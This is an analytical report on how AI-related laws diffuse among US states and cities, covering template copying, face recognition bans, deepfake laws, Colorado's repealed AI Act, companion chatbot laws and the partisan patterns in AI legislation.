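In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) looked beyond ALEC to 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They compared each state's law with the most similar earlier law from another state and scored the similarity from 0 to 100, based on how often each word appears. After accounting for why states adopt a policy at all, they estimated that the score would be about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least. With a different index of professionalism, the gap was about 14 points.

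Money for staff is the most likely reason. With pay and session length held constant, an extra $100,000 in staff spending per legislator was associated with a score about 4 points lower. But this result was no longer statistically significant in a model with weaker assumptions, so the evidence is stronger for professionalism as a whole than for staff in particular.

Legislators who lack staff can copy a bill's errors along with its text. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that cited the wrong federal statute because legislators had copied the mistake from an ALEC model. The governor vetoed it. Legislators can also borrow carefully. Indiana reused much of a Texas law on the surrender of newborns but changed the age limit and added protection for the parent's identity.

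Party may also matter. Linder and colleagues found that pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100 about one and a half times as often as pairs of Democratic bills. They attribute this to a more unified conservative agenda, though ALEC's templates could contribute.

The AI bills seem to break the pattern on professionalism. Outside Congress, most matches with the Lawyers' Committee and Workday templates are in Illinois, New York, California, Massachusetts and Washington, several of which have highly professional legislatures. But New York, Massachusetts and California also introduced more AI bills than any other state. The Brown study also counted introduced bills, and a single member can introduce a template in any legislature. Hansen and colleagues studied laws that had passed, after staff and committees had a chance to rewrite them. A bill copied from a template in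 New York may never pass, or may no longer resemble the template if it does.

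## Why did some limits on AI use travel while others stalled?

Limits on AI have spread furthest when they extended a law that states already had. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, and many of those laws added fakes to an existing offense. In 2024 Colorado passed a newer kind of law, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. No other state clearly followed, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Building on existing law may explain the difference, but explanations like this are easy to find once the outcome is known.

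### Five attributes of a policy

Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion* lists five attributes that Everett Rogers, a scholar of how new ideas spread, used to explain why people take up some innovations faster than others:

- **Relative advantage** is how much better a policy seems than whatever it would replace.
- **Compatibility** is how well it fits existing laws, practices and values.
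- **Complexity** is how hard it is to understand and carry out. This is the only one of the five that should slow adoption.
- **Trialability** is whether a government can try the policy on a small scale or for a limited time, as with a moratorium.
- **Observability** is how easily others can see its results.

In *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, Makse and Volden (2011) applied this list to 27 criminal justice policies in the American states between 1973 and 2002. They found that a policy's relative advantage, complexity and compatibility with past practice affected how likely states were to adopt it and how much geography and learning mattered. States may therefore follow their neighbors on one policy but not on another.

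These results may not fully apply to AI. A legislator in 1990 could compare a new sentencing rule with the old one, but many AI rules replace nothing, so their relative advantage is hard to judge. A policy's attributes can also change while its text stays the same, as happened with face recognition.

The table compares the main cases. It lists the two kinds of deepfake law separately because they spread at different speeds.

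| Limit | First adopter | Spread | How the text changed | Setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City bans on police face recognition | San Francisco, 2019 | About 23 cities by the end of 2021 | Some police exemptions; Portland added private businesses | New Orleans repealed its ban; no new bans in 2022 or 2023 |
| Election deepfakes | Texas, 2019 | 31 states by July 2026 | Most states chose labels over bans | Courts blocked laws in California and Hawaii |
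| Sexual deepfakes | Virginia, 2019 | 46 states by January 2026 | Many states amended older offenses | No comparable reversal |
| High-risk AI decisions | Colorado, 2024 | No clear follower | Disclosure and appeal rights replaced broader duties | Colorado repealed the law before it took effect |
| Companion chatbots | New York, 2025 | 11 states by June 2026 | Later laws added protections for minors | Arizona's governor vetoed a bill |

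### Face recognition bans

San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition applied to the city's own departments, including the police. It was part of a broader surveillance oversight law. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, promotes laws of this type, and 24 jurisdictions have adopted them. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, soon passed bans too. Campaigners then used the three cities as a model, according to The Daily Beast's *Facial Recognition Bans Coming Soon to a City Near You*.

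The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* has a blank for the city's name. One recital states that more than half a dozen cities, including Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, have passed bans. A council that used the template would therefore be citing other cities' bans as a reason to act, much as Griffin, Georgia, cited other adopters when it paused data centers. But the recital would be better evidence of what the ACLU expected to persuade councils than of what persuaded the council that used it.

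Roughly 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The digital rights group EFF counts at least 16 municipalities in the three years after San Francisco's ban. Many of the bans date from 2020, and the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd that year probably explain part of that cluster.

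Cities also changed facial recognition bans as they adopted them. Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17–2 for a ban that let its police keep using the technology to investigate human trafficking, as The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) reports. Portland, Oregon, went further than San Francisco by covering private businesses, with possible penalties of $1,000 a day, according to Akin Gump's *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*. Some bans still left police ways to use the software, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021), which examined 17 of them.

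Rising crime then made the bans harder to defend. In New Orleans, reported homicides over two years were 67 percent higher than in the two years before, and the police superintendent said officers needed the technology to solve crimes. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) also describes more lobbying by the companies that develop the technology. In July 2022 the New Orleans city council reversed its 2020 ban, with what Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) calls new "guardrails". Officers could now ask a superior for permission to use face recognition in violent crime investigations, according to Metz's *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*. Virginia ended its statewide ban on local police use of the technology the same month, a year after approving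 the ban.

Neither reversal is good evidence that the bans had failed, because homicides had risen nationwide, in cities with and without bans. Police use of face recognition in New Orleans after the reversal suggests that the ban had not hindered them much. From October 2022 to July 2023, they used it 13 times. They got five possible identifications, two of them wrong, and made no arrests as a result.

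State legislatures mostly limited facial recognition rather than banning it, and those limits kept spreading. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts 12 states with restrictions in 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, although California let its ban on use with police body cameras expire in January 2023. The most common rule, in seven states, forbids police to arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match. Only four states require a warrant, probable cause or a court order. Rules that interfere least with police work may spread furthest, but the numbers are small, and only two states require accuracy testing, even though it should interfere less than a warrant requirement.

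Bad experiences elsewhere have influenced at least one recent debate over facial recognition. *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (Holmes, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police chief banned the technology by directive in February 2026, after a contentious hearing attended by more than 60 residents. In WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026), an ACLU advocate pointed to Detroit, where false matches had led to wrongful arrests and expensive lawsuits. Milwaukee seems to have learned from Detroit's use of the technology, since Detroit had no ban to copy. Because Milwaukee's ban is a directive, the chief can withdraw it more easily than a council could repeal an ordinance.

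City bans on rent-setting software are a smaller case that also began in San Francisco. The software recommends rents to landlords, and critics say it lets competitors coordinate prices by pooling their data. San Francisco banned it in 2024, Philadelphia followed within months, and Minneapolis and Jersey City did so in 2025, the year New York became the first state to act. The federal government's August 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, the best-known seller of such software, gave the cities a reason to act besides one another's example. RealPage sued Berkeley in 2025, arguing that its ordinance violated free speech, which gave other cities a reason to wait. Unlike the face recognition bans, these laws restrict private landlords rather than a city's own staff.

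### Deepfakes in elections and sexual images

Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019. Few states joined them until 2023, when Michigan, Minnesota and Washington did, according to MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws* (2023). Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* (2026) counted 28 states in January 2026, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 by July. A month later, Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) reported about 29 with laws in effect. Laws in California and Hawaii have been blocked, which would account for the difference between 31 and 29, though the two totals come from different trackers.

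Of the first 20 states to regulate election deepfakes, 17 required a label and three (California, Minnesota and Texas) prohibited deceptive deepfakes, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). The laws vary more in their details. Most states with a time limit apply their rules in the 90 days before an election, while Texas uses 30 days. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to show when the deepfake was made and with what tool.

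In 2024 a federal judge blocked much of California's AB 2839, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire. Most of the 17 states that chose labels did so before the ruling, so it can't explain their choice. Their lawyers may have foreseen the problem, since American courts give political speech especially strong protection, or legislators may have been extending older rules that make campaigns disclose who paid for an ad.

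States' actions after the ruling are a better test, and the results are mixed. Legislators in Maryland, Massachusetts and New York still proposed prohibitions in 2025, and by July 2026 MultiState listed Maryland among four states that prohibit deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. At least one state therefore adopted the riskier version after California's had run into trouble in court. Wilson and Woynerowski, in *Don't California My Arizona*, urge states to adopt narrow disclosure rules like Arizona's, but this is a law firm's advice and doesn't show whether any legislature has followed it.

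In January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, while 28 had laws on election deepfakes. The comparison is useful because both kinds of law address the same technology and every state could have passed either. Many states already had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and all had laws against child sexual abuse material, so legislators could often add a few words on computer-generated images to an existing crime. A law on election deepfakes regulates political speech, and politicians may worry that it will apply to their own ads.

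Even the election bills did well by the standards of AI legislation. The bill tracker DU-CAID found about 130, of which 69 advanced, the highest rate of any type of deepfake bill. It suggests that legislatures everywhere saw a "manageable, concrete problem". That may well be right, but legislators also had an unusually direct interest because the fakes could depict them.

### Colorado's law and the states that did not copy it

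Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, resembled the European Union's AI Act. Governor Jared Polis expressed concerns when it passed and asked for changes before it took effect, according to National Law Review (2026). The legislature took two years and three sessions to agree on them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

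In 2025 Colorado legislators postponed the start date of the state's AI Act from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 9, 2026, and Governor Polis signed it five days later. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

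DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies no longer have to assess a system's likely effects in advance, but they must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support for the change. Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

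Similar bills failed or were narrowed in other states. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2024 but died in the House after the governor threatened a veto. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. Texas legislators started with a broad bill of the same type, but the law signed in June 2025 mainly prohibits building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms.

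A state may decline to copy a law because it has learned from another state's experience, but these decisions are uneven evidence of that. Connecticut's bill failed in the same month that Polis signed Colorado's, too early for Connecticut to learn from any difficulties there. Virginia and Texas acted the following year, after Polis had publicly asked for changes. However, Youngkin's stated reasons for his veto in Virginia were mostly about jobs and investment, objections that industry groups were raising in every state, so he might have vetoed the bill even if Colorado had never passed a law.

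Colorado's law never applied to any decision, so nobody could learn whether it reduced discrimination. Other states could learn only that it was expensive to prepare for and politically hard to keep. Gilardi's work on unemployment benefits suggests that politicians pay attention to that sort of information.

Standard methods don't answer this question well. An event history model codes Virginia in 2025 as a non-adopter, just as it codes a state where nobody had heard of Colorado's law. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, came closer by studying how states abandoned welfare-to-work policies between 1997 and 2002. If two states had the same policy and it failed in one, by measures such as employment or poverty, the other became much more likely to drop it. The effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar, and also when the other state's legislature was more professional. This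 design can't be applied to Colorado's law because no other state had the same policy.

Better evidence would come from states that kept reintroducing a bill like Colorado's. If sponsors removed the duties that Colorado was struggling with, and committee witnesses described those struggles, learning would be a good explanation. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) describes legislators moving that year from broad frameworks to rules for particular uses, which is at least consistent with learning.

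Every state also faced some of the same pressures. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat to wider worries about overregulation and mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and a European agreement to delay parts of the AI Act. EU negotiators reached that agreement in May 2026, when Colorado's bill was already close to passage, so it came too late to have much effect. The federal pressure could have discouraged many states at once.

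Colorado may have repealed its law partly because other states declined to copy it. Technology companies warned that the law would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. That threat is more believable against one state than against 20, because a company can give up Colorado's customers much more easily than a large part of the national market.

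### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots simulate a continuing relationship with the user, often by remembering personal details and asking about feelings. New York passed the first state law on them in 2025, and California followed that autumn. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* notes that Utah and Nevada had separately regulated chatbots used for mental health.

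Legislators filed 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in the first weeks of 2026, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), and by midyear the total was about 100 bills in 34 states. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington were among the first to enact one, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states by June and calls their laws "broadly similar". MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names the same 11 states, although it gives a total of twelve for 2026 and two of the 11 acted in 2025. By that list, nine states adopted a law in about six months, while election deepfake laws took more than four years to reach a similar number.

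The rules on how often a chatbot must remind people that it is not human are the clearest sign of copying.

| Required reminder | Adopted in 2025 | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | New York | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California | Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | – | Connecticut, Washington |

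All 11 states use the three-hour interval. Nothing about the harm makes three hours a more obvious choice than two or four, so the states are very unlikely to have chosen it independently. Seven of the nine later states also kept one of the two original versions unchanged. We can't tell from the interval whether a legislator in Idaho read California's law or received a draft from an advocacy group or a company.

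Other provisions expanded as the laws spread. Both 2025 laws require disclosure and a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. California's SB 243 added protections for minors, including reminders to take breaks and blocks on sexual content, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Most of the later laws also protect minors, and many go further than California by restricting romantic role-play, emotional manipulation or claims to be sentient. Georgia and Washington extended the crisis protocol to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island extended it to threats against other people. States still disagree about whether a company must check a user's age before the protections for minors apply.

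Pending bills contain further provisions, including parental controls and bans on chatbots giving advice that normally requires a medical or legal license, according to a comparison by Gluck and Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum. The later laws are mostly longer than the early ones, but Colorado's AI law got narrower when legislators revised it.

These additions were more likely a response to lawsuits by parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides than to evidence of how the first laws had worked. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and legislators elsewhere were filing bills within weeks, too soon to show how it worked. The lawsuits had received national coverage since 2024, which probably explains why so many states took up the subject at once. The New York and California laws then gave other states wording to work from, and may have influenced what later laws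 required more than whether states passed them.

Not every companion chatbot bill has become law. Arizona Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed one in June 2026. Mallinson and Jansa warn that early patterns can disappear as more states act, and only 11 have adopted these laws so far. The laws are also too new for courts or companies to have tested them much.

### Which attributes fit?

Compatibility with existing laws and practices best explains which limits spread. Sexual deepfake laws extended existing crimes, and labels on election fakes resemble older disclosure rules for campaign ads. The chatbot laws build on familiar ideas about warning consumers and protecting children. Bans on face recognition, by contrast, took away a tool police departments already used or wanted, and Colorado's law required many companies to set up procedures they didn't have. The pattern also appears among rules on the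 same subject, which is stronger evidence. Limits on police face recognition kept spreading after bans stopped, and Colorado's legislature could agree to keep disclosure but not the duty of care.

But compatibility could explain either outcome. If most states had copied Colorado's law, we could have said it spread because it fit with decades of civil rights law, which already forbids discrimination in hiring and lending.

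Low complexity fits three of the cases, since a label or a reminder is simpler than a program for managing the risk of discrimination. But a ban on police face recognition is also very simple, and it stalled after two and a half years. Simplicity may help a policy spread quickly at first without helping it last. An advantage of this explanation is that researchers can measure a bill's complexity in advance, for example by counting its duties and definitions.

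Observability, in Rogers's sense, is how visible a policy's results are. It does not explain why the chatbot laws spread, because almost no results were available when states copied them. The problems themselves did differ in visibility. The news can show a fake video or a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, while bias in a hiring system is hidden in statistics. Visible harm may well speed adoption in some other way, but counting it as observability changes Rogers's concept after the fact to fit the outcome.

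Trialability fits these cases poorly. A city can try a face recognition ban and repeal it, as New Orleans did, but the ease of repeal helped end the ban. Colorado repeatedly delayed its law, so the state never tried it. Relative advantage is the hardest to test because the main evidence that legislators saw an advantage in a policy is that they adopted it. The ban's relative advantage also changed in New Orleans within two years, so a fixed rating could not explain both its adoption and its repeal.

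Organized opposition is not one of the five attributes, but it may matter as much as any of them. Police departments and software vendors fought the face recognition bans, and technology companies fought Colorado's law, but few groups would publicly defend sexual deepfakes. Opposition depends partly on the attributes, since people resist rules that disrupt existing practice, so its effect is hard to separate from that of compatibility.

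Colorado offers the best available evidence that the policy itself matters. In 2026 its legislature and governor dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and adopted a chatbot law. Their party, their staff and the pressure from Washington were the same for both decisions, so the difference must come from the policies or the interests supporting each. Connecticut also passed a chatbot law after its broader AI bill failed in 2024.

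With five attributes and only four main subjects, some combination of attributes will always match the outcomes. A fairer test would have people rate bills on these attributes before the 2027 sessions and then compare the ratings with what passes. Colorado's replacement law would be worth including. If compatibility and simplicity matter as much as they seem to in these cases, other states are likely to copy it more often than they copied the original.

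## Which states pass AI laws?

In 2025, 46 of the 50 states enacted at least one AI law. In the first half of 2026, Republican-controlled states were almost as likely to enact one as Democratic-controlled states. The parties differ more in how many AI bills their legislators introduce and in how strict the laws are. It is less clear whether states follow one another on AI, because the most direct test uses data that end in 2022 and its results are inconclusive.

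### Bills have grown faster than laws

MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. The number of bills nearly doubled in a year while the number of laws rose by 45 percent, so the share of bills that became law fell from about 16 to 12 percent. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026).

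Many of these bills restrict nothing. MultiState counts bills that create task forces, establish a "right to compute" or fund AI education, along with bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. Other trackers define an AI bill differently, so their totals for 2025 vary widely. The table compares MultiState's count with those in Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026); Jamison and Palacios Figueroa's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (2026); IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), which uses NCSL's data; and the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) *The State of State AI* (2025).

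| Source | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | – | 159 | AI laws, with data center laws counted separately |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | Anything related to AI |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | More than 1,000 | About 100 | AI-related bills |
| IAPP | 589 | – | Bills on the private sector, including those in Washington, D.C., and two territories |
| FPF | 210 | 20 | Bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI |

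In the latest national count, Brennen found 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026. Brennen's comparable count for the same date in 2025 was 121 laws in 39 states. California has enacted several more laws since July. On December 1, a technology trade association reported that nearly every state in session in 2026 had introduced AI bills, but *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) gives no total.

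Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws. But the legislative calendar could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

### Which states introduce the most bills?

In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 bills for Brookings, with at least one from every state. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. Suppose nearly all rich states with Democratic governors introduced many AI bills, while other rich states and other states with Democratic governors varied. The method would identify the combination of wealth and a Democratic governor, whereas a typical regression would estimate how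 much each adds on average. Qualitative comparative analysis also allows for more than one combination leading to the same outcome.

They found two routes to a large number of bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both. Nevada and Virginia fit only the first, and Massachusetts and Connecticut fit only the second. The routes to few bills were a Republican-leaning electorate alone, or an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

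This study can't test diffusion because it doesn't measure what a state's peers had done or when. If Maryland's legislators introduced bills because they had read New York's, the data would look the same as if each state had acted alone. Copying among ideological peers could even produce the pattern Denford and colleagues found, since young, rich, Democratic-leaning states are likely to look to each other for examples.

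The article also dates its bills inconsistently, to January 2023 through October 2025 in one passage and to the 2025 sessions in another. The 2025 sessions are more likely, because a companion article on almost the same bills refers only to 2025. Either way, the article covers less than a third as many bills as MultiState found in 2025 alone.

Legislative capacity is another possible predictor. *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and ranked the states by the professionalism of their legislatures. California, New York and Massachusetts were near the top on both measures, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho, which rank much lower on professionalism, had one bill each. But Texas was 24th in professionalism and seventh in bills, and Virginia was 33rd in professionalism and fifth in bills. New Jersey was sixth in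 professionalism but only 13th in bills.

These rankings are hard to interpret because they use raw counts. A legislature that introduces many bills on every subject will also introduce many on AI, and New York's members often file the same bill in both chambers. Dividing AI bills by all bills introduced would better measure each state's focus on AI. The effect of party is also hard to separate from that of legislative capacity, because Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures in Langehennig's data and Republicans only two.

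### Which states turn bills into laws?

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses an event history model to study when states passed their first AI law. Its data cover 181 bills from 2017 to 2022, of which 27 became law. The table converts some of its estimates into odds, with the other factors held constant.

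| Difference between two otherwise similar states | Relative odds of a first AI law | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats control the state government | 8.9 times | 0.8 to 100 |
| Share of the national economy 1 point higher | 1.3 times | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Unemployment rate 1 point higher | 0.35 times | 0.13 to 0.96 |
| A neighboring state already has an AI law | 2.4 times | 0.4 to 15 |
| An ideologically similar state already has an AI law | 0.14 times | 0.01 to 1.6 |

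The last two rows test whether laws spread from state to state. Neither shows a clear effect, but this is weak evidence that states ignored one another. The interval for neighbors is wide enough that a neighbor's law could have cut a state's odds of passing one by more than half or multiplied them by 15. With so few laws, only a very strong influence would have been detectable.

Income per person and legislative professionalism made no clear difference either. Wealth may help explain how many bills a state introduces, but not whether it passes one. Democratic control seems to have helped states pass bills, but that estimate is also very imprecise. In Parinandi and colleagues' model of bill introductions, Democratic control had no clear effect, though each additional percentage point of the vote for Donald Trump lowered the odds of introduction by about 11 percent.

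Their clearest result on differences between states concerns unemployment. They suggest that legislators avoid AI bills in hard times because voters may see AI as a threat to jobs. The pandemic is another possible explanation, because in 2020 it sharply raised unemployment and cut many legislative sessions short. The model includes a steady trend over time but no separate baseline for each year, so the estimated effect of unemployment could reflect the lost sessions instead.

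Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, examined the outcomes of 386 bills as of October 20, 2025. States had passed 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6 percent), compared with 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust and a still smaller share of those meant to protect individuals. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills mostly built institutions and met little ideological resistance.

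Denford and colleagues also identified conditions under which bills did not pass, including a weak business environment, a workforce with few technical skills, and high income combined with a Democratic-leaning electorate. Some of the states that introduced the most bills were therefore among those where bills did not pass. They speculate that powerful technology companies in those states slow the bills down.

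But the "not passed" category in the Brookings data includes bills that were still pending, such as 80 percent of transparency bills in October. MultiState notes that 23 states let bills carry over from 2025 into 2026. A pending bill in one of those states may still have had a chance of becoming law, while one in a state without carryover would have expired at the end of the year. The apparent obstacles could partly reflect these rules. The Brookings data may also have missed some laws. In an earlier analysis of the 2025 bills, the team found that no ban on nonconsensual intimate images had become law, but MultiState counted 65 new deepfake laws by late November.

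Brennen's figures for 2026 are more useful for comparing the parties because they record whether a state enacted any AI law. A trifecta is a state where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. By July 1, 14 of the 23 Republican trifectas (61 percent) had enacted an AI law, compared with 11 of the 16 Democratic ones (69 percent).

Three of the Republican trifectas (Texas, Montana and North Dakota) had no regular session in 2026. Without them, the Republican share is 14 of 20, or 70 percent. California's later laws raise the Democratic share to at least 75 percent. The remaining gap is about one state, so party control is a very weak predictor of whether a state will pass some kind of AI law.

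### Which states pass strict laws?

Few of the state AI laws passed in 2025 impose duties on companies. MultiState counts 144 laws, of which 28 have mandates for private developers or deployers. Another 67 target deepfakes and other specific misuses of AI, 22 apply only to government, and 27 require nothing. A state can therefore pass several AI laws without changing what companies have to do.

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published before states had passed the last of the year's laws, lists 26 laws that impose mandates on the private sector. California passed eight of them, Texas four, and Nevada, New York and Utah two each, while eight other states passed one each. States with Democratic trifectas passed 16, states with Republican trifectas passed eight, and Nevada, which has a divided government, passed the other two. That is about one law per Democratic state and one for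 every three Republican states. Without California, the Democratic average falls to just over one law for every two states.

Texas and Utah are the most important exceptions to the party pattern. MultiState counts 38 major actions on AI in California, 16 in Texas, 15 each in Illinois and New York, and 14 in Utah, including laws, regulations and executive orders from all years. Utah also has one of the least professional legislatures in Langehennig's ranking, so it doesn't fit the explanation based on capacity either. Both states fit the party pattern better if we look at what their laws require. Texas narrowed its broad AI bill before passing it, and its other three mandates cover only sexual deepfakes, doctors' use of AI in diagnosis, and automated denials of health coverage. Utah's 2025 laws extended its disclosure rules and limited what mental health chatbots may do with a user's information.

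Republican states have also passed narrow rules that Democratic states adopted at about the same time. Brennen's broad count shows that six Democratic and eight Republican trifectas enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026. Iowa and Washington both restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut both limited prices set by algorithms. However, chatbot bills with Republican support more often include strong age checks and parental oversight.

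The party difference is clearest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the three states that have enacted laws to oversee the developers of these models: California, New York and Illinois. Democrats control all three, but all three also have large economies and professional legislatures, so these cases can't show which factor matters most.

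### When did AI votes become partisan?

Parinandi and colleagues also analyzed 3,003 votes by individual legislators on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. On consumer protection bills, they estimate that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes and an otherwise similar Republican an 84 percent chance. They found no clear party difference on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic development. Votes on AI also became more partisan over the period, and did so faster than votes on other subjects.

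The 16-point gap may not apply to Republicans who control a legislature. The consumer protection bills in the study come from seven states, and Democrats controlled the legislature in all of them except Idaho, so most of the Republicans in this part of the data were voting on a Democratic majority's bills. The study also covers only bills that reached a final vote, so it leaves out any that party opposition killed earlier.

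Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got responses from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65 percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to do it:

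- 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.
- Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support expanding the government's capacity and expertise in AI.
- 51 percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

The response rate was about 2 percent, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so it could easily miss moderate differences between the parties. The largest gaps are more reliable, and they fit the later pattern in which both parties pass AI laws but Democrats pass more of the strict ones.

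The case studies suggest that a bill's content can determine whether legislators split by party. In 2019 Idaho's Republican legislature unanimously passed a law on software that assesses whether a defendant should be released before trial. An early version would have required proof that the software was free of bias, but the sponsor dropped this after opponents objected. The sponsor kept public access to information about how the software works. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill. Regulation can therefore win Republican support when it protects an established industry.

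Illinois passed a law in 2019, with support from both parties, that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. In 2021 the legislature also required employers to report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against the change. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination in insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but its 2022 limits on facial recognition won some Republican votes.

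Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement was easiest when AI was a new issue that didn't clearly divide the parties, and when bills required only disclosure. Agreement became harder as bills touched on race, imposed stronger duties or attracted organized lobbying. But these factors often changed together. Colorado's insurance bill concerned racial discrimination and also drew lobbying from ten insurance associations, while six academics supported the facial recognition bill. One can't tell which factor mattered most from four cases, all of bills that passed.

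### What would a better test of diffusion need?

The test by Parinandi and colleagues treats very different laws as the same policy. Their list of AI bills includes Utah's 2020 university-business partnership and Colorado's 2021 insurance law. Colorado could hardly have copied Utah's text or learned much from Utah's results. A better test would follow one kind of law at a time, such as rules on companion chatbots or on health insurers' use of AI, and then combine the results.

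It would also need several measures that the Brookings studies lack:

- **Ideological peers.** Researchers would record whether similar states had already passed the same kind of law. A shared party platform could still produce the same pattern, so they would also need to compare the bills' wording.
- **Lawmaker networks.** Connecticut Senator James Maroney's multistate working group is an obvious place to start. Members probably joined because they already wanted AI laws, so researchers should compare subjects the group discussed with subjects it did not.
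- **Legislative capacity.** Staff, pay and session length should be separate from income, since a rich state can have a part-time legislature.
- **Session calendars.** A state should count as a possible adopter only when its legislature can act, which rules out Texas in 2026. Montana and Texas will also tend to act in the same years whether or not they influence each other.

The 2027 sessions will provide a better test of whether party control affects which states pass AI laws. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* reports that Democrats gained six new trifectas in November 2026, as well as the governorship and the House in Texas, where legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by November 20. A state's wealth and legislative staff change little in a year, so if states where party control changed begin to pass strict AI laws and similar states where it didn't change do not, party control will be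 a more convincing explanation than wealth or staffing. Voters' growing worries about AI could have contributed to both the election results and the laws, so researchers would also need to account for public opinion.

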